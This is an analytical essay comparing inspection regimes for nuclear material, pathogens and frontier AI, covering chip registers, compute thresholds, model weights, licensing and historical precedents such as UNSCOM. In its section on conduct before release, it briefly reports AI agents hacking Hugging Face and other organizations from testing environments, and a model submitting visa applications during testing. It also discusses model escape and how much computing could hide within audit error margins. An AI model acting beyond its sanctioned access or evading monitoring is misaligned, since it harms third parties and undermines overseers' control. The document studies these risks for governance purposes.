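One inspectorate for AI, biology and nuclear weapons would make sense if its inspectors could do roughly the same job at every site, but they would have to check very different things. Nuclear inspectors mostly measure metals that are very hard to produce. Biology inspectors would look for organisms that can multiply from a tiny sample. AI inspectors would look for computer chips, which are easy to count, and model weights, which are only files.

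*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arms-control and export-control arrangements and concludes that an international AI agreement would need robust verification. It contrasts the IAEA, the OPCW and the American-Russian START treaties, which all had inspections, with the BWC, which never did. Five cases are limited evidence, and inspectors in the stronger regimes also missed things, but almost no one seems to think that countries would comply with an AI treaty without verification.

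### Nuclear material

IAEA inspectors concentrate on whether any highly enriched uranium or plutonium has gone missing. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the work has four steps.

1. Declaration. The state tells the agency how much nuclear material it has, where it is and how each plant is laid out, and then reports any changes.
2. Accounting. Plant operators measure what comes in, what goes out and what remains, and keep books that the agency can audit.
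3. Seals and cameras. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit.
4. Inspection. Inspectors compare the books with the material. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

The central calculation is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

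The answer should be zero, apart from measurement error. To decide how large a shortfall matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough for one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran's 440 kg of unverified uranium was enriched to about 60 per cent, so it contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a country might need only weeks to turn the material into a weapon.

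Accounting alone cannot meet these goals at the largest plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be off by 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. Seals and cameras help because they can show that nobody opened a container, even when the scales are not accurate enough to rule out a loss.

None of these steps will find a plant that the state has not declared. After inspectors learned in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden, the IAEA developed the additional protocol, under which inspectors can also wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Even so, they often need a tip. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and inspectors then established the violations.

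### Pathogens

Accounting works for plutonium partly because plutonium does not grow. Some bacteria can double in number every half hour under good conditions, so after 20 hours a single cell could have about a trillion descendants (2⁴⁰), weighing roughly a gram. A scientist could take a speck from a declared vial, grow more of it elsewhere and put the vial back in the freezer, and the inventory would still match the records. Biology has no equivalent of the 8 kg figure for plutonium, because the smallest amount that matters is close to zero.

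Nearly all the material and equipment also has a legitimate use. Hospitals keep samples from patients, and vaccine makers grow dangerous pathogens. As Prior points out, even an attack can look like a natural outbreak at first. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

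The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme while it was a party to the BWC and one of the treaty's three depositary governments. According to Wasil and colleagues, the programme's main organization, Biopreparat, operated from 1973 to 1991 and employed over 50,000 people. It produced huge quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large it was only when two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

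Governments then tried to add verification to the convention. In 1991 its parties asked a group of experts to study possible measures, and from 1995 they negotiated a protocol. The draft would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, and the talks collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also worried that inspectors would expose companies' proprietary information.

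Both objections are difficult to satisfy at once, because inspectors with more access would be more likely to catch a cheat but would also see more commercial secrets. A cheat could hide, but a programme with 50,000 employees is much harder to conceal than one laboratory. Regular visits might have made Biopreparat slower and more expensive even if they had not exposed it. The protocol would have been of little use against a few people in a rented laboratory.

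The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, so its parties rely on annual reports about their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, a system they introduced in 1987. In recent years, only a little more than half have submitted a report. In 2022 they set up the current working group, whose subjects include compliance and verification, but it has not yet agreed on a text.

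### Chips and data centres

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium. Only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones, and every chip can carry a serial number. A data centre with tens of thousands of them needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide from satellites.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how governments might use this to enforce a pause in AI development. They propose a global register of chips, a record of each chip's owners from the factory onwards, and checks on buyers. They would also build limits into the hardware. For example, a chip might stop working without a fresh licence, or connect only to a fixed set of other chips. They acknowledge that some of these measures, particularly those that require new hardware, are not ready.

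Counting a company's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not what it is doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI progress by moving chips from research on new capabilities to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, a company cuts this research from 66 per cent of its computing to 20 per cent. To make such a change verifiable, AI companies would log every job that runs on their chips, with its purpose and chip-hours, and let auditors check the logs. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their auditing method too weak to withstand determined cheating, but think that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

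An error of 6 per cent is a good result for a new method, but it could still conceal a lot of work. A company with a million chips could hide 60,000 of them within that error. A chip such as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so about 32,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is enough to train many frontier models. As with the plutonium plant, the more material or computing a site legitimately handles, the more a cheat can hide within the margin of error.

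Inspectors could also live on site. Under START I, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, each country kept inspectors around the clock at certain facilities in the other. They checked every vehicle and container large enough to carry a missile. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company with about as much access as its own risk-assessment teams, which is much more than any AI inspector has today. But the company would be inviting these evaluators and could withdraw the invitation. Governments can also withdraw access, as Russia did in 2022 when it stopped inspections under New START, a successor to START I.

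### Threshold drift

A treaty that limits something has to set a threshold. For AI, the most common proposal is a limit on compute, the processing chips do to train or run a model. European Union law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, and California's frontier AI law uses 10²⁶.

The significant quantity for plutonium depends on physics, so it stays much the same from one decade to the next. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, because developers find better algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a capability takes T operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes:

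T / gᵗ

With g = 6, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶/36) two years later. The last column of the table below shows how many H100 chips could do the work in 90 days.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

An inspector could hardly overlook 32,000 chips, but 150 would fit in a few rows of an ordinary data centre.

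Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed for a given capability falls several times each year, and possibly ten times or more. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher figure for models that catch up with an existing capability. A commenter objects that the comparison includes models whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for poor algorithms, so later models could easily look efficient beside them. Some improvements also help mainly at very large scale, so someone with 150 chips would benefit less than the table implies.

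The training-compute thresholds used to regulate AI are already becoming outdated. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June and expects this to bring more of its own models under regulation.

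Lowering the threshold helps only temporarily. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. Each cut also covers more organizations, many of them harmless, so inspectors have more sites to visit.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for most proposed treaties that rely on monitoring compute. Some of these plans would let countries publish their algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guessed that a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the latest improvements. If that is right, counting chips could still hold back the most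 powerful models for a while. It could not keep older capabilities from spreading, and some of those may already be enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

A treaty could let experts revise its compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. This seems the best available approach, but the experts would need to know how much compute each model used, and AI companies usually keep such figures secret from competitors.

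Inspectors might instead measure the model itself. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but warned that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A company could therefore obey a limit on loss while its models kept getting more capable. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and of its ability to escape monitoring. That would probably work better than a single number, but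 governments could dispute it on many more points than a threshold of 8 kg of plutonium.

### Model weights

A trained AI model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent abroad in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. This makes it harder for inspectors to find than a missile, since START inspectors could look for vehicles big enough to hold one.

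Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium through accounting, because less plutonium remains. But copying an AI model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector could find the weights well guarded where the company said they were and still not know whether there was another copy in a different country.

Inspectors could check the copies of a model that they know about. A computer can calculate a short digital fingerprint of a model's file, which changes if anyone alters a single number in it. By comparing fingerprints, an inspector could confirm that a company is running the same model that evaluators tested, without reading the weights. Inspectors could also check who has access to the file and how well the company protects it, much as they might review security at a store of nuclear material. These security checks would serve no purpose if the developer had already published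 the weights.

A thief would still need chips to run the model, but not many, since one server with eight high-end chips can hold a terabyte of weights. Chip monitoring might prevent a thief from running a million copies, which matters if the worry is a vast number of AI agents working together. It would not prevent a small group from asking one copy how to grow a virus.

Vadim Kozyulin, of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, told Lenta.ru in October that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI was practically impossible, because advanced work is secret, the technology has many users and it spreads quickly into other systems. He seems right about AI in general and about stolen weights, but too pessimistic about the largest training runs, which only a few organizations can carry out.

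### Military and civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control depends on how easily observers can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely it has spread through the armed forces and the economy. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. That access also exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty if the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail for technologies with both problems, which they place in a "dead zone".

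They tested this idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Long-range rockets show how much it can matter whether states can tell military uses from civilian ones. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets took off from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

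A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. From the 1970s, both armies and businesses came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely has it spread? | What the theory expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Yes | A few uses | Good prospects for agreement |
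| Nuclear material | No | A few uses | Intrusive inspections that states can tolerate |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Throughout the civilian economy | Dead zone |
| AI | No | Increasingly throughout the economy and armed forces | Dead zone |

Like AI, nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, but it is confined to a few specialized places, so inspectors there learn very little about the rest of a country's military. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on the country's nuclear industry, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that the officials feared for military secrets outside that industry. Inspectors at a data centre might learn something about banks, hospitals and the armed forces if all three use the same machines, so rules for protecting secrets would be much more important than in nuclear inspections.

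The theory explains the nuclear case well, but it is less convincing about biology. Vaynman and Volpe say that specialized military units handle both chemical and biological weapons, and that both have civilian counterparts throughout industry. Yet they put only biotechnology in the dead zone, and chemical weapons have an inspectorate. Chemicals are easier to inspect because they don't reproduce, but the inspectorate's existence suggests that widespread industrial use need not rule out a treaty.

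Their conclusion about AI, that attempts to control it "will face insurmountable challenges", also goes well beyond their data. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and AI is largely one of these. They were also writing about controls on military AI. If a limit on training applied to everyone, inspectors would have to distinguish training from other uses of the chips, which job logs could help them do, but they would not have to find out whether a large training run was military or civilian. However, armed forces would also have to obey the limit, and the great powers might well refuse to accept that.

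For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict behaviour instead of capabilities, and monitor the effects of what others do. They concede that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for many cyberattacks, but it would be much too late for an engineered pandemic.

### Methods that inspectors could share

The methods divide roughly as follows.

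| Method | Nuclear material | Pathogens | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, audits and interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite images | Yes | Rarely useful | Yes, for large data centres | No |
| Seals, cameras and serial numbers | Yes | Of limited use | Yes | No |
| Balancing the books | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Technical tests | Radiation and isotopes | Genetic sequencing | Analysis of job logs | Tests of the model's abilities |

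Nuclear inspectors and chip inspectors have the most in common. One unit could buy and analyse satellite images for both, and the engineers who design seals for uranium containers could probably adapt them for racks of chips. All inspectors could use the same training in auditing records and interviewing staff. But the technical tests, which inspectors usually need to determine whether a suspicion is correct, have almost nothing in common. This favours separate inspectorates that share some services over a single corps that inspects everything. AI and biology are the hazards with the strongest connection, but their inspectors would have some of the least to share.

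A confidential channel for informants would be useful for every hazard. Defectors revealed the scale of Biopreparat, and an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. In both cases, people with inside information revealed more than routine verification had. AI companies have thousands of employees, some of whom might know about a hidden training run or an undeclared copy of a model that counting chips would not reveal. One office could receive such reports for all the regimes without the right to enter a laboratory, but it would need specialists in each field to judge which were credible.

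## States, laboratories and companies as the parties to be governed

An international institution has to reach whoever does the dangerous work, so the kind of institution that could govern each hazard depends partly on who that is. An informant at a uranium plant usually works for a government or a company licensed by one. An informant at a leading AI company works for a private business that has signed no treaty. In biology, the informant might work for a university, a hospital, a drug company or an army.

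### Who does the work

About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and nine have nuclear weapons. The plants that make weapons-usable material usually cost billions of dollars and take years to build. Even where a private company owns a plant, the government licenses it and can close it, so a treaty between states reaches nearly everyone who holds the material. The IAEA applied safeguards at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. In 2025 its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

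Biology has some large, expensive sites too. Scientists study the most dangerous viruses, such as Ebola, in maximum-containment laboratories, where they wear pressurized suits or handle the viruses inside sealed cabinets. Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz, who track these laboratories, counted 51 in operation in 2023 and 18 more planned or under construction. A small team of inspectors could visit all of them every year but would miss most of the risk, because thousands of less secure laboratories handle pathogens such as influenza, and someone making a virus illegally would have good reason to avoid a well-known, guarded site.

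Governments therefore rely on national law, research funders and the companies that sell DNA. In 2024, for example, the US government announced that researchers with federal grants would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. A year later it ordered officials to rewrite the policy. Such a rule can quickly change the habits of a whole profession, but it does not bind anyone who pays for the work privately.

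Nobody keeps an official register of DNA suppliers, but there are probably a hundred or more. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders, has long estimated that they hold about 80 per cent of world capacity. A customer they refuse can try a supplier outside the consortium, or buy a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA.

Frontier AI is much more concentrated. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. Perhaps ten companies make models that come close, depending on where one draws the line, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. But some developers publish their model weights, and nobody can count the people who run these open-weight models, the best of which are only some months behind the strongest models.

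| | Nuclear material | Life sciences | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | States and companies they license | Universities, hospitals, companies, armies | A few private developers, and anyone who downloads open weights |
| Rough number | Over 1,300 locations under safeguards | 51 maximum-containment laboratories (2023), thousands of others, perhaps 100 or more DNA suppliers | About ten developers at or near the frontier; unknown numbers of users |
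| Cost of entry | Usually billions of dollars | Sometimes only thousands | Hundreds of millions or more to train a frontier model; very little to use an open one |
| Who can stop it | The government | Employers, funders, DNA suppliers, governments | The developer, its government and, to some extent, its chip supplier |

Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* groups AI with biotechnology, as dual-use technologies that are far harder to control than nuclear weapons. That fits open-weight models, but training a frontier model is more like running an enrichment plant, because few organizations can afford it and they need large, visible sites. An AI institution would therefore have to deal with a handful of powerful companies and also with everyone who later gets similar abilities for almost nothing. It could control the companies much better than the public, so it might mainly delay the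 spread of dangerous abilities. If open models were nine months behind frontier models and testers found a dangerous biological ability as soon as a frontier model acquired it, governments would have about nine months to strengthen DNA screening.

### The difference in money

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The IAEA's regular budget for the whole year is €442.1 million. At about $1.15 to the euro, Anthropic took in that much in under three days, and the equivalent of the agency's annual verification budget in little more than one. Revenue is not profit, and Anthropic spends heavily on computing, but no nuclear operator is this much richer than its inspectors.

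This matters most for hiring. An AI inspectorate would need people who understand frontier models, and the companies it inspects could offer them several times the salary. Member states could contribute more, but they have just held the IAEA's budget flat. A fee on developers would be more promising. A fee of 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $200 million a year, roughly what the IAEA spends on verification. The fee would have to be compulsory so that a company could not stop paying after an unwelcome finding.

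### Conduct before release

Many proposals for AI rules, including the leaders' statement of September 2026, focus on when a company releases a model. But a developer may use a new model internally for months, to write code or do research, and may never sell it. Testing only before release would leave this internal use unchecked, just as inspecting an enrichment plant only when it exports something would leave the material it keeps unchecked.

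Models have already caused trouble outside the companies that built them. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while still in testing. According to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have admitted that their programs hacked other firms and government agencies from supposedly controlled testing environments. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports a State Department spokesman's account of an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing. The incident prompted the first action by a White House task force on AI.

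A rule that applies only at release also gives companies a reason to keep their most dangerous models to themselves. That might protect the public from misuse, but someone could still steal the weights, and the model could still escape. If a model helps its developer build a stronger one, outsiders may not learn how fast the company is progressing until much later. To guard against loss of control, an institution would need companies to report a model when training ends, and perhaps before it begins.

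Anthropic was probably right to restrict access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, because it gave defenders time to fix their software. But a private company decided which organizations would get a tool that mattered to the security of every country, and no international body had a say. A company with less money or fewer scruples might have sold the model to anyone.

### The September accord

The American government's main response so far has been to ask companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord of fewer than 400 words. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Each promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee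 to read the auditor's reports. According to AFP, the controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and companies should ensure that their AI does not hack other systems "in unintended ways".

That last promise does not appear to depend on release, so in this respect the accord covers more than a pre-launch testing rule would. The accord is also very weak. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalty for a breach. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply, and pointed out that an audit would not stop such incidents. He added that companies cannot simply ignore a voluntary code when demands for regulation are growing. The accord also allows for later legislation.

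Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company should also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Letting companies hire their own auditors has a poor history in finance, where Arthur Andersen, for example, approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company.

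The accord's coverage is also incomplete. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese developer is a party. An international institution could adopt the accord's useful parts, such as outside audits and board responsibility, but it would have to make them compulsory and choose the auditors itself.

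### Duties on states only

Under a traditional treaty, governments make promises and are responsible for everyone in their territory. This works well for nuclear material. The state signs the safeguards agreement, and its regulator makes plant operators keep the records that inspectors check. Such treaties work less well against smugglers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with parts from private workshops in several countries. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 within three months of Khan's confession in 2004, partly to make every government police such businesses.

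The BWC already obliges its member states to prevent anyone in their territory from making biological weapons, and Resolution 1540 repeats much of this obligation. Many governments lack the laws or the staff to carry it out, so a stricter treaty would achieve little without money for national regulators.

An AI treaty would depend mainly on the United States and China. If both joined, their governments could reach nearly every frontier developer. If either stayed out, its companies would have no obligations under the treaty, however many other countries signed. Governments would also be vouching for work that they understand less well than the companies do.

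### Licences held by companies

A licence puts the duty on the organization that does the work. An AI company might need one before training or running a model above some threshold, including for internal use. The conditions could include having outsiders test the model, protecting its weights and reporting incidents promptly. A company that broke the conditions would lose its licence.

The Euratom Treaty is a nuclear precedent for international rules that bind companies directly. Under it, operators in the European Union report on their nuclear material to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors and can impose sanctions. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel company under outside administration for four months for breaking safeguards rules. Outside Europe, national regulators already license nuclear plants, so an international licence would add little except cost.

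In biology, it would be practical for an international body to license DNA suppliers and maximum-containment laboratories, but licensing every university laboratory and hospital would overwhelm it. It could instead require DNA suppliers to sell only to customers whose institutions a national regulator had approved, and so regulate many laboratories through a few firms.

Licences suit frontier AI best because there are about ten developers and an institution could assign a team to each. Licences cannot restrict people who already have open weights, but they could require developers to test models before releasing more weights. They might also protect the leading companies from competition if newcomers could not afford to meet the conditions, so the licensing threshold should exclude smaller models.

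An international official could revoke Anthropic's licence, but only American authorities could make the company switch off its computers. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a partial solution, in which an international organization would certify countries whose regulators met its standards, and members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. This combines a licence for the company with a duty on the state, and seems better than either alone, but members would find it difficult to threaten the United States with such a ban.

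### Company seats

Companies could also help run the institution. The Asilomar organizers call AI companies "geopolitical actors". The companies also know more about their models than any government does. The International Labour Organization has given private groups votes since 1919. Each member state sends two delegates from government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes separately.

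Nuclear companies work with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without having seats on it or voting on whether a country has broken its safeguards commitments. *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden, 2026) describes how companies plan for inspection when they design a plant, which is cheaper than altering it afterwards. They also attend the agency's training days and show their products at its safeguards symposium. The agency gets much of the industry's knowledge this way.

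It is hard to say who would hold the seats for biology. A few DNA suppliers could send delegates, but they would not represent the universities and hospitals where most of the work happens. AI has few enough companies to give each one a seat, but it is also the field with the greatest danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the businesses it regulates.

On a board of 16 states that decides by a two-thirds majority, six states can block a proposal. If four companies also had seats, a proposal would need 14 of the 20 votes, so seven members could block it. Companies that voted together would need only three states to join them to block a proposal. The companies might instead vote against one another's interests, for example by supporting strict rules that would mainly hurt a rival.

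Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the voluntary September accord on AI standards, although Meta is one of the companies it is supposed to restrain. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework".

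Companies could still capture the institution if they were kept off its board, because governments often speak for their own industries and inspectors may hope for jobs at the companies they inspect. But a minister who protects a company must at least answer to other people too. Developers could sit without votes on a technical committee, where they would have to disclose test results and incidents, subject to protection for trade secrets. The International Labour Organization can give employers a vote partly because workers also have one, but no group has an equally obvious claim to a vote that would balance the AI companies'.

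Giving companies seats would cause an extra problem in an all-hazards institution. With full voting rights, an AI developer could help decide whether inspectors should visit a uranium plant, and the nuclear-armed states would be very unlikely to accept that. The founders could let each company vote only on its own field, but they would then need a separate board for AI.

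## Earlier attempts to cover several weapons at once

In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear-armed state, proposed handing uranium plants to an international body. Today's nuclear-armed states would hardly let outsiders help run theirs. The proposal was the first of several attempts to deal with the most dangerous weapons through one institution or one rule.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create an Atomic Energy Commission. The commission was supposed to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and all other major weapons suited to mass destruction, but in practice it argued about the atomic bomb.

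The American proposal grew out of a State Department report named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the officials who oversaw it. Their advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspection alone would fail. If countries could run their own enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and every dangerous plant, and that individual countries keep harmless work such as medical research. Any enrichment plant run by a country would then have been a violation, whatever its purpose.

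Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a version of this to the commission in June. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first, with controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto or to let foreigners own its mines. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan in December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

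The Baruch Plan failed even though it covered only one hazard and only one country had the weapon at the time. An AI version would probably run into the same argument about what should come first, because the United States would want to keep its lead until verification worked and China would want limits first. It would also have to separate dangerous work from harmless work. The Acheson-Lilienthal report hoped that chemists could "denature" uranium and plutonium so that nobody could use them in a bomb. That proved too optimistic, and the science of testing AI models is much less mature. Still, Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revived the report's concept of international control for AI in 2024.

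### The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction

In August 1948 another UN commission, which dealt with conventional arms, defined weapons of mass destruction to establish which weapons were outside its remit. The definition covered atomic explosives, radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. It divided work between two commissions and created no obligations, but the General Assembly reaffirmed it in 1977 and diplomats still use it.

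The clause about future weapons does not fit AI well, because a frontier model is general-purpose software that most people use for things like writing code. Punzi (2024) argues in *New technologies and AI* that AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, either by making traditional weapons easier to build or by manipulating people with convincing falsehoods. Neither argument is persuasive. If a model helps someone make a virus, the virus is the weapon and the model is more like laboratory equipment. Propaganda can do enormous harm, but not in the way an atomic bomb does.

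A better candidate would be an AI system built for attack, such as software that could shut down a continent's power grids. The definition might well cover such a system if it could kill enough people. It would not cover a model that escaped from its developer, because nobody would be using that model as a weapon.

Classifying AI as a weapon of mass destruction would also achieve little by itself. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to ban all new types of weapons of mass destruction in advance. Western governments replied that nobody could verify a ban on unknown weapons, and preferred a separate treaty for each new weapon as it appeared. The UN General Assembly has discussed the subject every few years since, but has not produced a treaty. The label matters mainly where an existing treaty uses it. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing weapons of mass destruction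 in orbit, so a government that classified frontier models as such weapons would have to explain why a satellite could carry one.

Governments agreed in 1948 that future weapons might count as weapons of mass destruction, but in the 78 years since, they have not agreed to add one. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes an all-hazards institution could simply extend its mandate to new dangers.

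### Two inspectorates in Iraq

The closest thing so far to a shared inspectorate operated in Iraq. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 km. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) took on the biological, chemical and missile work. The IAEA remained responsible for the nuclear work, with help from UNSCOM, which chose the undeclared sites to visit and provided aircraft. Iraq had to let inspectors go anywhere, and sanctions on its oil exports were to continue until it had disarmed.

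| File | Inspectors | Main results by the end of 1998 | What was still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA | Exposed secret enrichment and bomb design; removed all weapons-usable material by 1994 | A few questions about foreign help and designs |
| Missiles | UNSCOM | Accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported | Some warheads and fuel |
| Chemical | UNSCOM | Destroyed over 38,000 munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent | How much of the nerve agent VX Iraq had made |
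| Biological | UNSCOM | Exposed a programme that Iraq had denied; destroyed its main plant | Whether Iraq had destroyed everything it made |

To the IAEA's embarrassment, its inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre before the war without noticing the weapons programme. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks leaving a site with equipment for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September another team found documents on bomb design and refused to give them back, so Iraq held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. By 1998 the agency had a coherent picture of the programme and saw no sign that Iraq could still make a bomb.

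UNSCOM had the most trouble with biology. For four years Iraq denied having made any biological weapons. UNSCOM then learned from suppliers that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. This was far more than Iraqi hospitals could have used, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin. It didn't admit filling bombs and missile warheads with them until August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Tracking growth medium worked quite well, at least against a programme of this size, even though inspectors can't account for the bacteria themselves.

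Putting chemical, biological and missile inspections under UNSCOM probably helped. Iraq's programmes shared managers and foreign suppliers, and the specialists who counted warheads needed to know which ones Iraq had filled with biological agents. But the same commission, with the same powers, accounted for nearly all the imported missiles and never fully accounted for the biological programme. The nature of each hazard seems to have mattered more than how the inspections were organized. Leaving nuclear inspections to the IAEA also did little harm, because UNSCOM supplied most of what the agency lacked. On the whole, Iraq is a better example of linked regimes than of a merger.

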